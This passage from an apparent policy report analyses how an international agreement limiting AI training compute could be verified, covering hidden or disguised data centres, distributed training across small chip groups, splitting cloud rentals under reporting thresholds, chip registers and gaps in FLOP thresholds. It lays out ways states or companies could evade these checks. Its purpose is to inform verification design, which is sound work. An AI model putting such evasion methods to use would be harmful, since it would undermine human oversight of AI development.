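Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A site with that many chips would finish the example run in about 58 days. The site would be hard to identify by its power use, since an estimated 500 data centres worldwide have capacities above 10 megawatts, and most data centres do not house AI chips. If computing per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same work will need only 2.3 megawatts in two years, making such sites even harder to find.

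A state can also disguise the site. Wasil and colleagues mention putting it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, says that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but that finding sites with 1,000 is uncertain and finding those with fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult.

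They nevertheless set the limit for unmonitored groups at 16 H100 chips or the equivalent. Any larger group would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen chips use about as much power as 18 homes, so nobody could find them from a satellite. The limit assumes that they are too slow to matter. At the example's speed, they would need about 50 years to reach 1e25 FLOP, or about 20 years with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that the MIRI draft assumes.

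### Training spread over many sites

These figures assume that each site works alone, because ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips. DiLoCo, a family of methods developed largely at Google, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange and average compressed summaries of how their weights have changed.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that keeps every group of chips within the 16-chip limit, connects them over ordinary 100-megabit internet lines and has two years to finish. The cheapest arrangements were:

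| Size of run | Groups of chips | Cost of hardware | Size of an efficient central run with equal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3e24 FLOP |
| 1e25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4e24 FLOP |
| 1e26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1e25 FLOP |

For a run of the example's size, 34 small groups would therefore cut the time from decades to two years, or to about four with the example's slower arithmetic. The results get worse in larger runs, partly because averaging many diverging copies wastes work. A small group also has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

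Nobody has carried out the runs in this table, but the methods have already trained models with billions of parameters. Ansari cites a 2025 review that found start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters, about a third as many as the example model. According to Rahman, its chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing rather than waiting for data, and the developers compressed the corrections 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, also from 2026, can mix different types of chip in one run and carry on when some of them fail. A verifier that found one site and cut its power might therefore only slow the run rather than stop it.

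Spreading a run across sites helps a cheat most under a low ceiling such as 1e24 FLOP, where it costs little more than a large house. At 1e26 FLOP, the cheat would have to buy computing power equal to some 75,000 chips and operate thousands of sites without anyone revealing them. A state that could hide larger sites would find this easier. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than training in one place, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

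Companies under national rules have a simpler option, which Ansari calls compute structuring. A developer rents chips from several cloud providers and keeps its use of each below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. The providers would have to compare customer records to notice.

Ansari also cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. That argument goes too far for now, because frontier training still depends on specialised chips from a few factories. But Ansari thinks large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

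### Finding the chips and gathering them in

Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading types, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, as in Plan A. Older chips, however, are already scattered. The MIRI draft estimates that 100,000 to one million H100s have been smuggled into China. Five per cent of the lower figure would fill the 5,000-chip site.

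The draft gives governments 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, register it and move it into a declared facility. The register would list each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and would have to count broken ones as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Gathering chips in fewer places, as Plan A also does, gives inspectors fewer sites to visit and makes it easier to switch everything off if the agreement collapses.

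A hidden 5,000-chip site could finish two example runs within those 120 days. Under a staged alternative mentioned in the draft, governments would declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would secure the largest sites sooner but leave more time to hide the rest.

Governments could check each other's registers against manufacturers' sales records, customs data and unusual payments, then inspect suspicious buildings. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to let rivals into sensitive military bases, and that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. An honest state would then struggle to prove that its bases contained no hidden cluster.

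Whistleblowers could expose training that sensors cannot detect, because even a small data centre needs technicians, suppliers and people who know how to train models. Rewards can encourage them to come forward. Wasil and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid $83 million to three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. But an employee of a secret state project would risk prison or worse, so a whistleblower programme would also need to offer a safe way to make contact and somewhere for the person to go.

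The readiness estimates below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart and date from November 2024. "Now" means a measure needs no new technology, though it would still need governments to agree.

| Measure | Ready | How a prover might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Now | Leave smuggled chips off the register |
| Satellite images and power data | Now | Use small or disguised sites |
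| Customs and financial records | Now | Use older or locally made chips and shell companies |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Keep the team small and isolated |
| Limits on data flow between groups | Within two years | Develop training methods that communicate less |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years | Extract a chip's key and fake its reports |
| Re-running declared work | One to five years | Claim repeated work that never took place |

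Rahman proposes adding a memory limit to the 16-chip rule. The rule counts computing speed, so a developer can choose slower chips with plenty of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as roughly 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. The example run's 2.8-terabyte checkpoint would fit in the A100s' memory but not in the H100s'. With a memory limit, the developer would have to train a smaller model or divide a large one among several sites, and both waste computing.

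If these checks cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. This method is reliable and available today, but the owner loses all the income the chips would have produced.

### What a FLOP threshold misses

Even if the verifier finds every large run, a fixed number of FLOP will train a more capable model each year. Barnett gives a range of annual gains from threefold, which MIRI's team used in setting its thresholds, to sixtyfold. The table applies both rates to a model as capable as the one from the example run.

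| | Threefold gain: FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips | Sixtyfold gain: FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1e25 | 50 years | 1e25 | 50 years |
| After one year | 3.3e24 | 17 years | 1.7e23 | 10 months |
| After two years | 1.1e24 | 5.5 years | 2.8e21 | 5 days |

In the faster case, a developer could legally train the model after two years without telling anyone, because the run would fall below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

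Reinforcement learning creates a different gap, because a developer could pre-train a model openly, with approval, and then improve it in secret. The developer could also start from one of the many powerful models whose weights are public. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use of a model and needs little communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that limits on data flow would do little to slow training that consists mostly of this work. The draft's separate ceiling of 1e23 FLOP for further training of older models is meant to address this, but 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in about six months.

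Models can also become more capable during use by reasoning at length before answering. Generating a million tokens of reasoning would take the example model 4e17 FLOP, none of which counts towards a training threshold. Barnett notes that this may matter less if dangerous results require enormous amounts of reasoning, because only large clusters could run that much and the verifier would already be monitoring them.

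Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling below the largest runs of 2025, partly to leave room for better algorithms, and raises the possibility of reducing the limit on unmonitored groups to eight chips. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, halving the limit makes up for less than eight months of progress, and at the sixtyfold rate it makes up for about two months. Repeated cuts would eventually bring ordinary consumer computers under surveillance. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months.

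A government that only wants to supervise the most capable models of the day has less need for lower thresholds. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so those developers will probably stay ahead, and Scher and Thiergart accept that watching them may be enough for this purpose. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would have to cover other developers too.

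Such a treaty would have to cover more than pre-training. It could require approval for reinforcement learning above a much lower threshold, with the model's generated attempts included in the count, and for large-scale use of the most capable models. Barnett describes policing use either by looking for forbidden work, such as weapons development, or by checking that chips run only approved models. Either method would reach much further into everyday computing than controls on training, because a model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. Deleting a dangerous model would not remove the need to police use, since hidden copies might remain. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of such a model would be far less burdensome than containing it afterwards.
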